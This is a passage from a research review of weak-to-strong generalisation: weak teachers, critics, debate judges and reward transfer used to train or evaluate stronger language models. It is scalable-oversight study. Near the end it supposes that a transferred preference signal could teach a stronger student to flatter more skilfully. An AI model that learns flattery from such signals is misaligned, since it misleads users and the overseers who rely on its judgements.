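The first row is the most impressive, because the teacher was no better than the untrained student, yet the student gained about 15 points from the teacher's unfiltered traces. In the other two rows, the teacher is weaker only in size. Reinforcement learning had put it about 15 points ahead of the untrained student, and the 14B student trained on all the traces still scored slightly lower than the teacher.

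The paper's main claim is that weak supervision recovers about 94 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. This figure comes from the 1.5B teacher and the 7B student on MATH. The student scored 60.2 per cent before training, 79.0 after training on the teacher's correct traces, and 80.2 after reinforcement learning without a teacher. Selecting the correct traces required an answer key. When the student was trained on all the traces, it scored 71.2 per cent, and recovery fell to 58 per cent.

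The smallest teacher, with half a billion parameters, scored 32.2 per cent on MATH. Training on all its traces lowered the 7B student's score from 60.2 to 52.0. This still counts as recovering 41 per cent of the gap, because the paper measures recovery from the teacher's score. Training on only the correct traces raised the student's score from 60.2 to 69.2.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the structure of a trace matters more than whether its answer is right. Their best evidence is that training only on traces with wrong answers raised every student's average score by at least 13 points. They also compared the 1.5B teacher with a 32B model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The larger model was more accurate on the AMC, an American maths competition (42.5 against 27.5 per cent), but was the worse teacher. A 7B student scored 71.2 per cent on MATH after learning from the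 small teacher and 67.2 per cent after learning from the large one. Its AMC scores were 52.5 and 40.0 per cent, a difference of only five problems on a 40-problem test.

Correct traces still gave the best average for every student. According to the paper's text, wrong traces did better than unfiltered ones for the 7B student, but its results show 43.8 for wrong traces and 45.6 for unfiltered ones. The wrong traces also came from harder questions, because teachers fail those more often, and selecting them requires an answer key, just as selecting correct traces does. The experiment also doesn't separate the form of a trace from the quality of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the small teacher for correct answers on MATH, so the teacher may have learned better methods as well as a better layout.

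Some of the gain may also come from the student learning to finish with a usable answer. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the untrained 7B student scored 14.1 per cent. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the student probably often failed to state an answer in the required form. After training on the 1.5B teacher's traces, it scored 31.8 per cent, only a little above guessing.

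### Clean easy problems or noisy hard ones?

A weak supervisor could avoid problems it can't solve and train the student only on easier ones, hoping that the ability carries over. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used a measure much like recovery in the filtering experiments, with every score taken on hard questions:

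supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

The experiments used open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers paired science questions for ages about 8 to 11 with harder ones for age 13, and high-school science questions with college ones. They also paired trivia questions that combined one or two facts with ones that combined four or five, and GSM8K problems of two or three steps with ones of six to eleven. They put up to ten examples in the prompt, trained a simple classifier on the model's representations, or fine-tuned part of the model. Easy data usually recovered 70 to 100 per cent of the gap. It could do better than hard data if the hard data was noisier or cost more to collect, which is likely in specialised fields. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people who have physics doctorates, or are studying for them, get up to 40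 per cent of some specialised physics problems wrong.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the questions are. This fits the GSM8K results with Llama2-70b, where four flawed solutions in the prompt were enough to reveal most of the model's ability. But Hase and colleagues used the datasets' own correct answers as the easy labels, so their supervision was limited in difficulty rather than weak. The step from high school to college is also modest, and they found signs that performance begins to decline when the gap in difficulty is large enough.

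He, Yin and Peng (2024) recommend nearly the opposite in *Guiding Through Complexity*. They took 42,274 hard maths problems with correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini break them into 67,328 easier subtasks. In a small sample, solutions to the hard problems averaged 13 steps and solutions to the subtasks averaged 6. The researchers then replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of the correct solutions with wrong ones sampled from GPT-4o models, and trained Llama-3-8B on either the hard problems or the subtasks.

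Students trained on hard problems did better than those trained on subtasks on all five tests, which ranged from the American SAT to olympiad questions. A student trained on hard problems with 90 per cent wrong answers beat one trained on subtasks with only 10 per cent wrong answers by about 11 points on MATH and about 17 points on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam. Training on hard problems produced MATH scores that varied by only 4.6 points across the whole range of error rates.

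How much wrong answers matter depends on how wrong the solutions are. He and colleagues read 60 wrong solutions from each of several models and counted the steps that were illogical or irrelevant, but not sound steps that only carried forward an earlier mistake. In GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions, 11.7 per cent of steps were bad, or one or two steps in a 13-step solution. In those from a version of Cohere's Command-R model, 40.0 per cent were bad. About nine in ten answers from each model were wrong, but students scored 44.8 per cent on MATH after training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions and 32.8 per cent after training on Command-R's. With an earlier version of Command-R, 62.6 per cent of steps were bad, and training on hard problems did worse than training on subtasks in four of the five tests.

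This matters for weak supervision because GPT-4o-mini was better at maths than the student. Its wrong solutions are nearly correct, while a weak teacher's are likely to resemble Command-R's or be worse. The comparison also covers only five teacher models, which differ in more than their error rates. He et al. propose testing the explanation directly by inserting bad steps into a single model's solutions.

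The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues mostly measured how well a few easy examples elicit an ability the model already has. The student in *Guiding Through Complexity* had already trained on elementary and middle-school maths and on the easier MATH problems, so it had probably gained most of what it could from easy problems. It then trained on tens of thousands of long solutions, which can teach new methods as well as elicit ones the model already knows.

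Training on both hard problems and subtasks worked slightly better than training on hard problems alone. Adding subtasks with few errors to hard problems with 80 per cent wrong answers raised the average over the five tests from 33.6 to 36.0 per cent. Such gains are hard to distinguish from noise, because a student trained on hard problems with 20 per cent wrong answers averaged 32.9 per cent, less than the student trained on hard problems with 80 per cent wrong answers.

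Another option is to train a model on easy problems to judge solutions instead of writing them, on the idea that judging is easier to learn. He and colleagues describe a study by Sun and colleagues, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), in which an evaluator trained on easy problems improved another model's performance on hard MATH problems. Training the evaluator still requires correct labels, but only for problems that people can mark.

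### Learning from attempts that failed

An agent has to act, see what happens and act again, whereas a model solving a maths problem can write the whole solution without outside feedback. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* tests weak supervision of agents in three simulated environments. In WebShop the agent searches for a product that meets a customer's requirements and buys it. In ScienceWorld it carries out school science experiments, and in AlfWorld it does household tasks. WebShop and ScienceWorld score the agent from 0 to 1 on how well it completed the task, while AlfWorld gives only 0 or 1.

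The teacher, Llama2-7B, first learns from expert demonstrations. It then attempts each training task several times, with more randomness in its output so that the attempts differ. The researchers merge these attempts into a tree. Two attempts share a branch while they take the same actions in similar situations, and split where their actions differ. If one side of a split usually leads to a high score and the other to a low one, the choice there was probably important.

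One method trains the student on these splits using DPO, with the better continuation as the preferred response. The other searches the tree for a good path and trains the student to imitate it. The search method is called Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play board games. At each split, it follows the branch with the highest value of:

r/c + γ · √(ln C / c)

Here r is a branch's total score, c is the number of visits to that branch, C is the total number of visits, and γ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried branches. Suppose one branch has an average score of 0.6 over four visits, another scored 0.4 on its only visit, and γ is 0.5. The values are 0.92 and 1.03, so the search tries the second branch again, despite its lower average. After many rounds, the search builds the final path by choosing the branch with the best average score at each split.

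The student was Llama2-13B. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Student trained on expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Student trained on splits in the tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student trained on paths from tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

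The ceiling model was trained on expert demonstrations and then on comparisons between those demonstrations and its own attempts. Tree search gives PGRs of 88, 108 and 89 per cent against this ceiling. The method also worked with newer models. When Qwen2.5-7B taught Qwen2.5-14B, the student scored 76.1 on WebShop, compared with 65.5 for its teacher and 71.7 for a student trained on expert demonstrations.

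Comparing attempts that share a beginning worked better than comparing randomly paired ones. On AlfWorld, a Llama3-8B student scored 59.7 after training on expert demonstrations, 60.4 with randomly paired attempts, 61.9 with pairs from the tree that share a beginning, and 65.7 with tree search. More attempts per tree did not always help. On ScienceWorld, the score rose from 57.6 with five attempts to 58.2 with six, then fell to 54.9 with seven.

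In this method, the weak model supplies the attempts and the environment scores them. Every complete path in the tree the paper describes follows the actions of one real attempt, so the search mainly selects a promising attempt rather than creating a better one. The paper's listed baselines do not include training the student on the teacher's highest-scoring attempt at each task, which would be a natural comparison. Both methods would need the environment's scores to choose between attempts.

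The paper also gives a theoretical argument that a student trained on the splits can outperform one trained on expert demonstrations. The argument assumes that a better policy exists and that learning the preferences in the tree brings the student closer to it. The second assumption takes for granted much of what one would want to know about a weak teacher, namely whether learning from it improves the student.

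### The hardest problems so far

Olympiad questions are the hardest problems in these experiments. Llama3-70b was a much more capable student than its predecessor. Yang and colleagues found that a few examples in its prompt were enough to bring out most of its ability on GSM8K and MATH, and that further training made little difference or did harm. They therefore moved to OlympicArena, a collection of olympiad problems from several subjects, with Llama3-8b-instruct as the teacher.

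This is the purest test of weak supervision among these studies, because the teacher had no extra training on correct solutions to the task and the student's 6,020 training questions came without answers. The teacher answered 37 of the 313 test questions correctly (11.8 per cent), the naive student 39 (12.5 per cent) and the student trained with the full method 49 (15.7 per cent). The full method's ten-question advantage over naive fine-tuning could be partly luck. The first stage of training brought no improvement over the teacher. The researchers could not calculate PGR, because they had no correct training solutions with which to train a ceiling model.

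Scores are higher where answer keys played a larger part. On another olympiad benchmark, Yuan and colleagues' 32B student rose from 26.8 to 48.0 per cent after learning from all the 14B teacher's traces. However, that teacher had learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and scored 44.7 per cent itself. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a filter that needed labelled maths problems, but on AIME problems their larger student did only slightly better with filtered labels than with unfiltered ones.

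The agent tasks are much easier than the eleven-day translation of Bun. In one WebShop example, the task was to buy a concealer in the right shade for under 40 dollars, and the student trained on expert demonstrations repeated the same wrong actions until it failed. The maths and science tests are harder, but only the final answer counts. Yang and colleagues left out OlympicArena's code-generation problems and the questions that need expert marking.

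## Does richer feedback than a label help?

Suppose a weak supervisor reads a 13-step solution with one faulty step and marks it wrong. The mark doesn't show the student which step is faulty or how to fix it. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, however long the output, and a supervisor's mistakes reduce this further. When right and wrong outputs are equally common, a label from a supervisor who is right 90 per cent of the time carries about 0.53 bits. At 60 per cent accuracy it carries about 0.03 bits, so it would take more than 30 such labels to match one that is always right.

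Researchers have tried giving the student or its supervisor more information than a label, such as written criticism, a debate, or a record of how training changed another model. Each has raised scores on some tasks. But detailed feedback can be wrong too, and most of these experiments still rely on correct answers at some stage.

### Critiques from a weaker model

A reader who can't complete a proof can often notice that it skips a case. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models. A weak model that can't solve a problem may still give the strong model a useful hint, for example that a condition is missing.

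They first tested this without any training. The strong model answered a question, the weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. On GPQA Diamond (a subset of the graduate-level science test) and IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions, such as length limits), a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model commented on answers from a 14-billion-parameter one. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B commented on answers from Qwen3-8B. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

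| Test | Strong model alone, one attempt | With weak critique, one attempt | Strong model alone, 16 attempts | With weak critique, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

In the 16-attempt columns, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, but a user would need the answer key to know which attempt was right. The single-attempt columns are more realistic, and the AIME gain there is two problems out of 60.

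Much of the large IFEval gain may come from looking at the instructions again rather than from the critic's advice. The experiment has no comparison in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. However, Jin and colleagues also reused harmful critiques, choosing where possible ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even with these, the model solved 88.0 per cent of IFEval in 16 attempts, compared with 77.8 per cent when it did not revise. On GPQA, it solved 83.3 per cent with harmful critiques, slightly below the 83.8 per cent without revision, so the content of the advice seems to matter more there.

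The researchers then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, repeats these steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak model comments on each answer.
3. The strong model uses the comment to revise the answer.
4. A filter keeps the comment if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
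5. The strong model trains to respond without the comment as it would with it.

In the last step, two copies of the strong model process the original answer, and only one has the comment in its prompt. Suppose the comment is "check the units". The copy with the comment might give the word "converting" a probability of 40 per cent at some position, while the copy without it gives 5 per cent. Training moves the second copy's probability towards the first's. An answer of a thousand tokens provides a thousand of these comparisons, whereas a label provides one mark for the whole answer. The updated model then writes new answers with new mistakes, and the critic comments on those.

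Jin and colleagues do not specify how the filter determines whether a revised answer is correct. Their 129 science training questions come from GPQA, which has an answer key, so the filter probably uses that key for those questions. Their instruction-following data resembles IFEval, where a program can check whether a response meets the requirements. The weak model probably doesn't judge the revised answers, because the method is meant to avoid having it judge complete answers.

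Without the correctness check, the filter could still check whether a comment is relevant and useful, but a misleading comment can look relevant. The best guide to the remaining benefit is the single-attempt gain from unfiltered critiques, which was 1.5 points on GPQA and 3.3 on AIME. However, those models revised their answers at test time, and Jin and colleagues report no training on unfiltered comments.

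Training with the filter raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, accuracy rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent by the sixth round, then fell to 39.3 by the tenth. The sixth-round score is the best of ten measured on the test questions, so it probably overstates the gain. The training experiments had no student trained on weak labels and no ceiling model, so nobody can calculate PGR or tell whether critiques beat labels.

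### A catalogue of typical mistakes

Small models' mistakes can also help a larger model. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) collected mistakes from small models and showed them, with critiques, to a larger model as it worked on new problems. The larger model received no training.

To build the collection, the researchers had three small Qwen models answer about 15,000 maths questions from GSM8K and MATH, five times each, and kept only the wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then wrote a critique of each one and labelled the type of failure, such as a missing constraint or a skipped step. In the more successful version of the method, the researchers identified the small models' most common types of failure and put up to five matching examples in the large model's prompt.

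This works only if large and small models fail in similar ways. Wu and colleagues ranked failure types by frequency and found a correlation of 0.91 between the small Qwen models combined and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The correlation was only 0.46 between small Llama models and the large Qwen model. A catalogue of one family's mistakes is therefore a poorer guide to another family's, and human mistakes might be a poorer guide still.

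The 72-billion-parameter model scored 84.0 per cent on MATH with the critiques and 80.5 with five correct examples in its prompt. The paper's overall average was 59.2 per cent with the critiques and 59.0 with a vote among five sampled answers. The critiques' main advantage over voting is that they used about a fifth fewer tokens per MATH question.

The small models contributed less to this result than the term "weak-to-strong" suggests. They supplied mistakes but did no supervising, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques and an answer key identified the failures. The average score on four maths tests was 56.8 per cent with five correct examples, 57.3 with the small models' wrong answers but no critiques, and 59.9 with the full method. When the researchers shuffled the failure labels on the critiques, the score was 57.8, so matching the critique to the likely failure matters.

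### Debate as help for the supervisor

Researchers can give a critique directly to the student, but they usually give a debate to the supervisor in the hope of improving its labels. Lang, Huang and Li, who proposed the selective method described earlier, combined debate with the standard experiment in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

Two copies of Qwen-14B debate whether a proposed answer is right. One argues that it is, the other argues that it isn't and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies. The researchers add the transcript to the question and fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model on these inputs with correct labels. They do this four times with different debates, average the four models' predictions, and use the averages as weak labels to train a Qwen-14B student. The student therefore still receives one number per example, and only the smaller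 models supervising it are given the debate transcripts.

| Task | Teacher without debate (%) | Naive student (%) | Student with debate method (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR, naive → debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 44 → 76 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 51 → 69 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 30 → 57 |
| Anthropic preferences | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35 → 70 |

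Accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.1 points, even though the increases in PGR look large, and this gain includes the benefit of averaging four teachers. When Lang and colleagues replaced the debate with a single model arguing for a randomly chosen answer, the student did about as well as with naive fine-tuning, which suggests that the opposing argument contributes to the gain.

All four tasks are two-way classification. The preference data is the closest to open-ended work, but even the ceiling model scored only 50.8 per cent on it, barely better than guessing. The PGR of 70 per cent on that data therefore means little.

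Debate has also had mixed results as an aid to judging. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate's advantage over having the judge answer directly depended on the task.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies conditions under which debate helps even when the judge can see everything. The study uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions. A strong model proposes a solution and defends it. In a debate, the same model, in a separate role as critic, also says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, which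 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

Adding the critic raised the judge's score on code by 14.0 points for a large Qwen pair, but by only 7.3 with a simpler prompt. On the grid puzzles, it raised the score by 14.0 points for a Gemini pair and 15.7 for a Claude pair. It made no clear difference for two other pairs, both on code. Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, which matters because approving a wrong solution during training would reward the mistake. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts.

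In the critic-judge pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the pairs that did not improve. In one of these, a 20-billion-parameter judge showed its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, that fell to 16 to 31 per cent, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written.

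A judge that benefits from a critic overall can still do worse when the critic is wrong. An accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that the large Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identifies, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on hard problems, so bad advice may not explain the whole difference.

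Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic beats the judge before relying on debate. That test requires some problems with known answers. They measured only the accuracy of the labels and did not train a model on them.

### Passing on what training changed

A model that has gone through reinforcement learning contains information about what the training rewarded. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, extract this information by comparing a small model before and after reinforcement learning. For an answer y to a given question, they calculate:

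shift(y) = log P_after(y) − log P_before(y)

P_before and P_after are the small model's probabilities for y before and after training. The shift is positive if training made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The shift for a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' shifts, so a long answer provides a signal at every token.

This difference can stand in for the original reward. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum:

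log P_after(y) − log P_before(y) = r(y)/β − log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so the shift ranks the answers exactly as the reward does. Real training only approximates this optimum.

Feng and colleagues then train the strong student to favour answers with a high shift, with a penalty of weight α for moving away from its own starting point. In the ideal case, the trained student's probabilities are proportional to:

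P_student(y) · (P_after(y) / P_before(y))^(1/α)

In an example with a one-token answer and α = 1, the small model gives "check" a probability of 0.10 before training and 0.30 afterwards, so the shift is log 3, or about 1.10. The strong student already gives "check" 0.50. Imitating the small model would lower this towards 0.30, even though training made the small model more likely to use "check". Applying the shift instead multiplies the student's weight on "check" by 3, to 1.5. If the small model's other tokens all fell in the same proportion, from a total of 0.90 to 0.70, the student's weight on its other tokens becomes 0.50 × 0.70/0.90, or about 0.39. The student's new probability for "check" is then 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.39), or about 0.79.

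The experiments showed the same contrast. Reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.5 to 51.3 per cent. A seven-billion-parameter student started at 56.7 per cent. Imitating the small model lowered its score to about 50, while training on the shift raised it to 63.1. Qwen3-4B also improved, from 72.5 to 77.6.

The method can also save computation. Reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the shift took about four hours on eight processors. With the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, training the small model and transferring the shift worked better than training the large model directly.

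The signal may become less reliable later in an answer, which is a concern for long tasks. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer gave an AIME score of 48.8 per cent, while training on the first 6,000 gave 45.6 per cent. Feng and colleagues suggest that the later parts of the student's answers are too unfamiliar to the small models for the comparison to be very informative.

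The small model learned from rewards based on whether its maths answers were right or wrong, so it did not have to judge the larger model's work, or even its own. The result is good evidence that a small model can store a reliable training signal for a stronger one to reuse, but much less evidence that a weak overseer could produce that signal.

### Working without an answer key

Any of these kinds of feedback could exist without a checkable answer, but something would have to replace the correct answers behind it.

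The supervisor could compare the original answer with the revised one and keep the critique if the revision is better, much as people chose between answers in Ye and colleagues' label-repair experiment. Jin and colleagues did not try this, and it would bring back some of the judging they wanted to avoid.

A catalogue of mistakes seems easier to adapt to open-ended tasks, because an experienced researcher can recognise a missing control group without knowing what the best experiment would be. Wu and colleagues extended their method to biology, chemistry and physics, but they used GPQA questions, which still have correct answers.

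Researchers have tried some of the other ideas with preferences instead of correct answers. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Li et al. (2025) had a strong model set out relevant considerations as a small decision tree. A weak model then chose the most informative ones when labelling. They report that this worked on six preference datasets. As in debate, the weak model makes the decision using information from the strong model.

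The shift produced by reinforcement learning could likewise come from a small model trained on human preferences. Feng and colleagues name as the closest earlier method weak-to-strong preference optimisation, which steers a stronger model with the reward implied by a weak model's alignment training. The formula applies to any reward, including a bad one. If raters had favoured flattering answers, the shift would favour flattery too, and a stronger student might be better at flattering.

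Elasky and colleagues propose that work on debate move on to tasks that a judge scores against a list of criteria. For example, a critic might point out a confounding factor in a proposed experiment, and the judge could check that claim more easily than the value of the whole proposal.

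## Does it work when there is no single right answer?

Strong models have learned to write better chat replies from weak supervision, according to the people and models that compared them. But the replies were short, and the largest experiment has no ceiling model, so nobody can calculate its PGR. On similar data, a strong model that labelled its own examples did slightly better than one that learned from human labels, which makes it hard to tell how much a weak supervisor contributes.

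### Replacing the answer key

When a task has no single correct answer, researchers need another way to score a model. They can compare its choices with human preference labels, use another model to judge its output, or give a judge a rubric (a list of criteria to check). PGR depends on the scores of the teacher, the student and the ceiling model, so faulty scoring can distort it in ways that are hard to notice.

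Random mistakes in human labels do the least harm. If a teacher, a student and a ceiling model pick the better of two responses 60, 72 and 80 per cent of the time, PGR is 0.6. If 20 per cent of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured scores will average 56, 63.2 and 68 per cent. PGR is still 0.6, but the gap between teacher and ceiling has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so chance differences between the models' scores affect PGR more.

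Mistakes that the raters share are more serious. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 pairs, the raters prefer the longer response although the shorter one is better. A ceiling model trained on their labels learns the same preference. The table shows the results if the student picks the shorter response in all 10 of these pairs and the teacher picks it in 5.

| Model | Picks the better response | Agrees with the raters |
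|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60 | 60 |
| Student | 72 | 62 |
| Ceiling | 70 | 80 |

PGR is 2/20, or 0.1, when measured against the raters, but 12/10, or 1.2, when measured against the better responses, so the student has beaten the ceiling. Shared habits like this one may explain some of the poor recovery on chat preferences in the 2023 study. PGR can also come out too high, because if the teacher has the raters' habit and passes it on, the student gets credit for copying a mistake.

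PGR is also harder to interpret when the judge is a reward model, because PGR gives every point equal weight but a reward model's points have no fixed meaning. If the teacher, student and ceiling score −1, 0 and 1, PGR is 0.5. Taking the exponential of each score gives 0.37, 1 and 2.72, which keeps the models in the same order but lowers PGR to 0.27.

A model judge can also disagree with the human labels that define the ceiling. In an example about a lethal poison from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o compared several models' replies with the one marked as preferred in the dataset. It rated two of them as safer than the preferred reply, one from a weakly supervised student and the other from the model trained on the true labels.

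A rubric misses whatever its criteria leave out. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on 32 creative-writing prompts, three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its writing an average of 5.38 for following instructions, up from 4.98 before training. But a story can follow every instruction and still be dull, so a PGR based on this score would not show how much writing ability the student had recovered.

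### Safety, toxicity and legal questions

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, criticise earlier experiments for using two-way classification in place of practical alignment tasks. But two of their own three tasks are also two-way classification, and the student writes free text only in the toxicity task.

In the safety task, GPT-2 small taught GPT-2 medium to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, using 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe examples. The teacher scored 72.5 per cent, the student 75.0 and the ceiling 86.3, a PGR of 18 per cent. The researchers then trained several teachers on different random samples and combined their votes. This raised the teachers' combined score to 73.1 and the student's to 75.4, but PGR fell to 17 per cent because the teachers improved more than the student. ChatGPT wrote safe prompts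 for the dataset, so the models may have partly learned to recognise ChatGPT's style.

The legal task comes from LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. The models had to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The student did better than its teacher, but it did not have to write a legal argument or even answer the question.

For the toxicity task, GPT-1 and GPT-2 continued prompts taken from web text. Perspective API, an automatic tool, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The teacher averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200. The paper gives a PGR of 0.373, but its formula gives (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259), or about 0.63. The printed figure appears to be the share of the gap that remained.

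The higher figure is encouraging because the student wrote less toxic text than its teacher. However, Perspective API did not measure whether the text was useful or even coherent, so a bland continuation can score very well. The models are also very small by current standards, and Ye, Xiao and Hui cite earlier evidence that making a model larger has little effect on its toxicity. If so, the task is a poor test of whether weak supervision can bring out abilities that only a larger model has.

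### Several abilities at once

Most open-ended work draws on several abilities. Someone planning an experiment has to know the subject, reason about causes and do some arithmetic. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested whether a student can learn several abilities from weak labels at the same time. They used Qwen-1.5 models and eight datasets, including school maths, science questions, fact-checking, reasoning about time, and turning commands into sequences of actions.

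The students answered in text, but an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer, so none of the tasks was open-ended.

Training one student on all eight kinds of weak label worked about as well as training a separate student on each. When the researchers replaced the labels for one ability with worse ones, the student's other abilities got only slightly worse, if at all. This would be useful in practice, because a supervisor who is bad at one kind of task would not spoil the student's performance on the others. But each question tested mainly one ability, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a single task needs several.

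Zhou and colleagues also had the trained student relabel the data, then trained a new student on these labels. This worked worse than training on the teacher's labels, even though the first student had been more accurate than the teacher. They attribute this to overconfidence and to a lack of variety in the first student's labels.

Their remedy is another filter, made in these steps:

1. The trained student relabels the teacher's examples.
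2. A reward model learns to accept labels on which teacher and student agree, and to reject the student's label where they differ.
3. The reward model selects which of the teacher's labels to keep.
4. A strong model trains on all the weak labels first and then on the selected ones.

With the smallest teacher, a half-billion-parameter model, PGR rose from about 30 to about 50 per cent. It stayed above 30 per cent in larger pairs, including a 32-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter student. This is good evidence that weak labels can support a range of abilities, as long as each question has a reference answer.

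### Learning to write helpful and harmless replies

In Lyu, Yan and colleagues' *MACPO* (2024), the student, Llama2-70b, wrote full replies to people's messages. Its three teachers were Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b. The messages came from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. The teachers trained on good replies to half of the messages, then wrote their own replies to the other half. A naive student only imitated those replies.

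In the MACPO method, the student instead trains on pairs of replies, using DPO to favour one over the other. The preferred reply comes from a teacher. If there are several teachers, the method uses the reply most predictable to the student, on the theory that surprising replies are more likely to be bad. The rejected reply comes from a copy of the student trained to behave badly. The teachers then train on the student's replies in the same way, which should give the student better replies to learn from in the next round.

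The next table gives average scores from a separate reward model. In the "self-rewarding" method, the student scores its own replies and learns from comparing them.

| Training method | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 38.3 | 58.5 | 51.4 | 49.4 |
| Confidence loss | 37.1 | 59.3 | 50.8 | 49.1 |
| Self-rewarding, best round | 51.8 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 56.6 |
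| MACPO, first round | 58.1 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| MACPO, third round | 69.8 | 70.3 | 63.5 | 67.9 |

The reward model that produced these scores has only 6.9 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the student, so it could easily miss qualities that only a more capable model would detect. Human comparisons are therefore more convincing. People preferred MACPO's replies to the confidence-loss student's in 91 per cent of comparisons on the helpfulness data, 69 per cent on the harmlessness data and 90 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. They preferred MACPO's replies to the self-rewarding student's in 80, 66 and 56 per cent of comparisons on the same three datasets.

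This is one of the clearest signs that training with weak teachers can improve free text. But MACPO also used more information than the naive student. The researchers made the badly behaved copies by training versions of the teachers on replies known to be bad, whereas the naive student learned only from attempts at good replies. Some of the improvement may come from the extra human labels.

The main comparisons include no student trained on the correct labels for the second half of the data, so there is no ceiling from which to calculate PGR. It is also doubtful that the scores measure an ability particular to strong models, because the seven- and eight-billion-parameter teachers improved in each round too, and eventually scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter students trained with the other methods. If a small model can learn to write replies that score this well, the experiment provides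 little evidence about supervising work that the teacher could not do itself.

### Transferring a small model's preference training

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, also had the student write free text, but they did not use replies from the weak model as labels. They compared the small model before and after it had trained on preferences, as Feng and colleagues later did for maths. The student learns to change its own probabilities in a similar way. For each reply y in an existing dataset, training minimises:

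[γ · log(P_student(y) / P_start(y)) − log(P_after(y) / P_before(y))]² / length of y

P_start is the strong model's probability before this training, and P_before and P_after are the small model's probabilities before and after its own training. γ controls how much the strong model amplifies the small model's change. If γ is 0.1 and training made a reply twice as likely in the small model, the strong model's target is to make that reply 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely. The signal comes from the difference between the two versions of the small model, so the dataset does not need to mark the better reply. Training even worked on replies that people had rejected.

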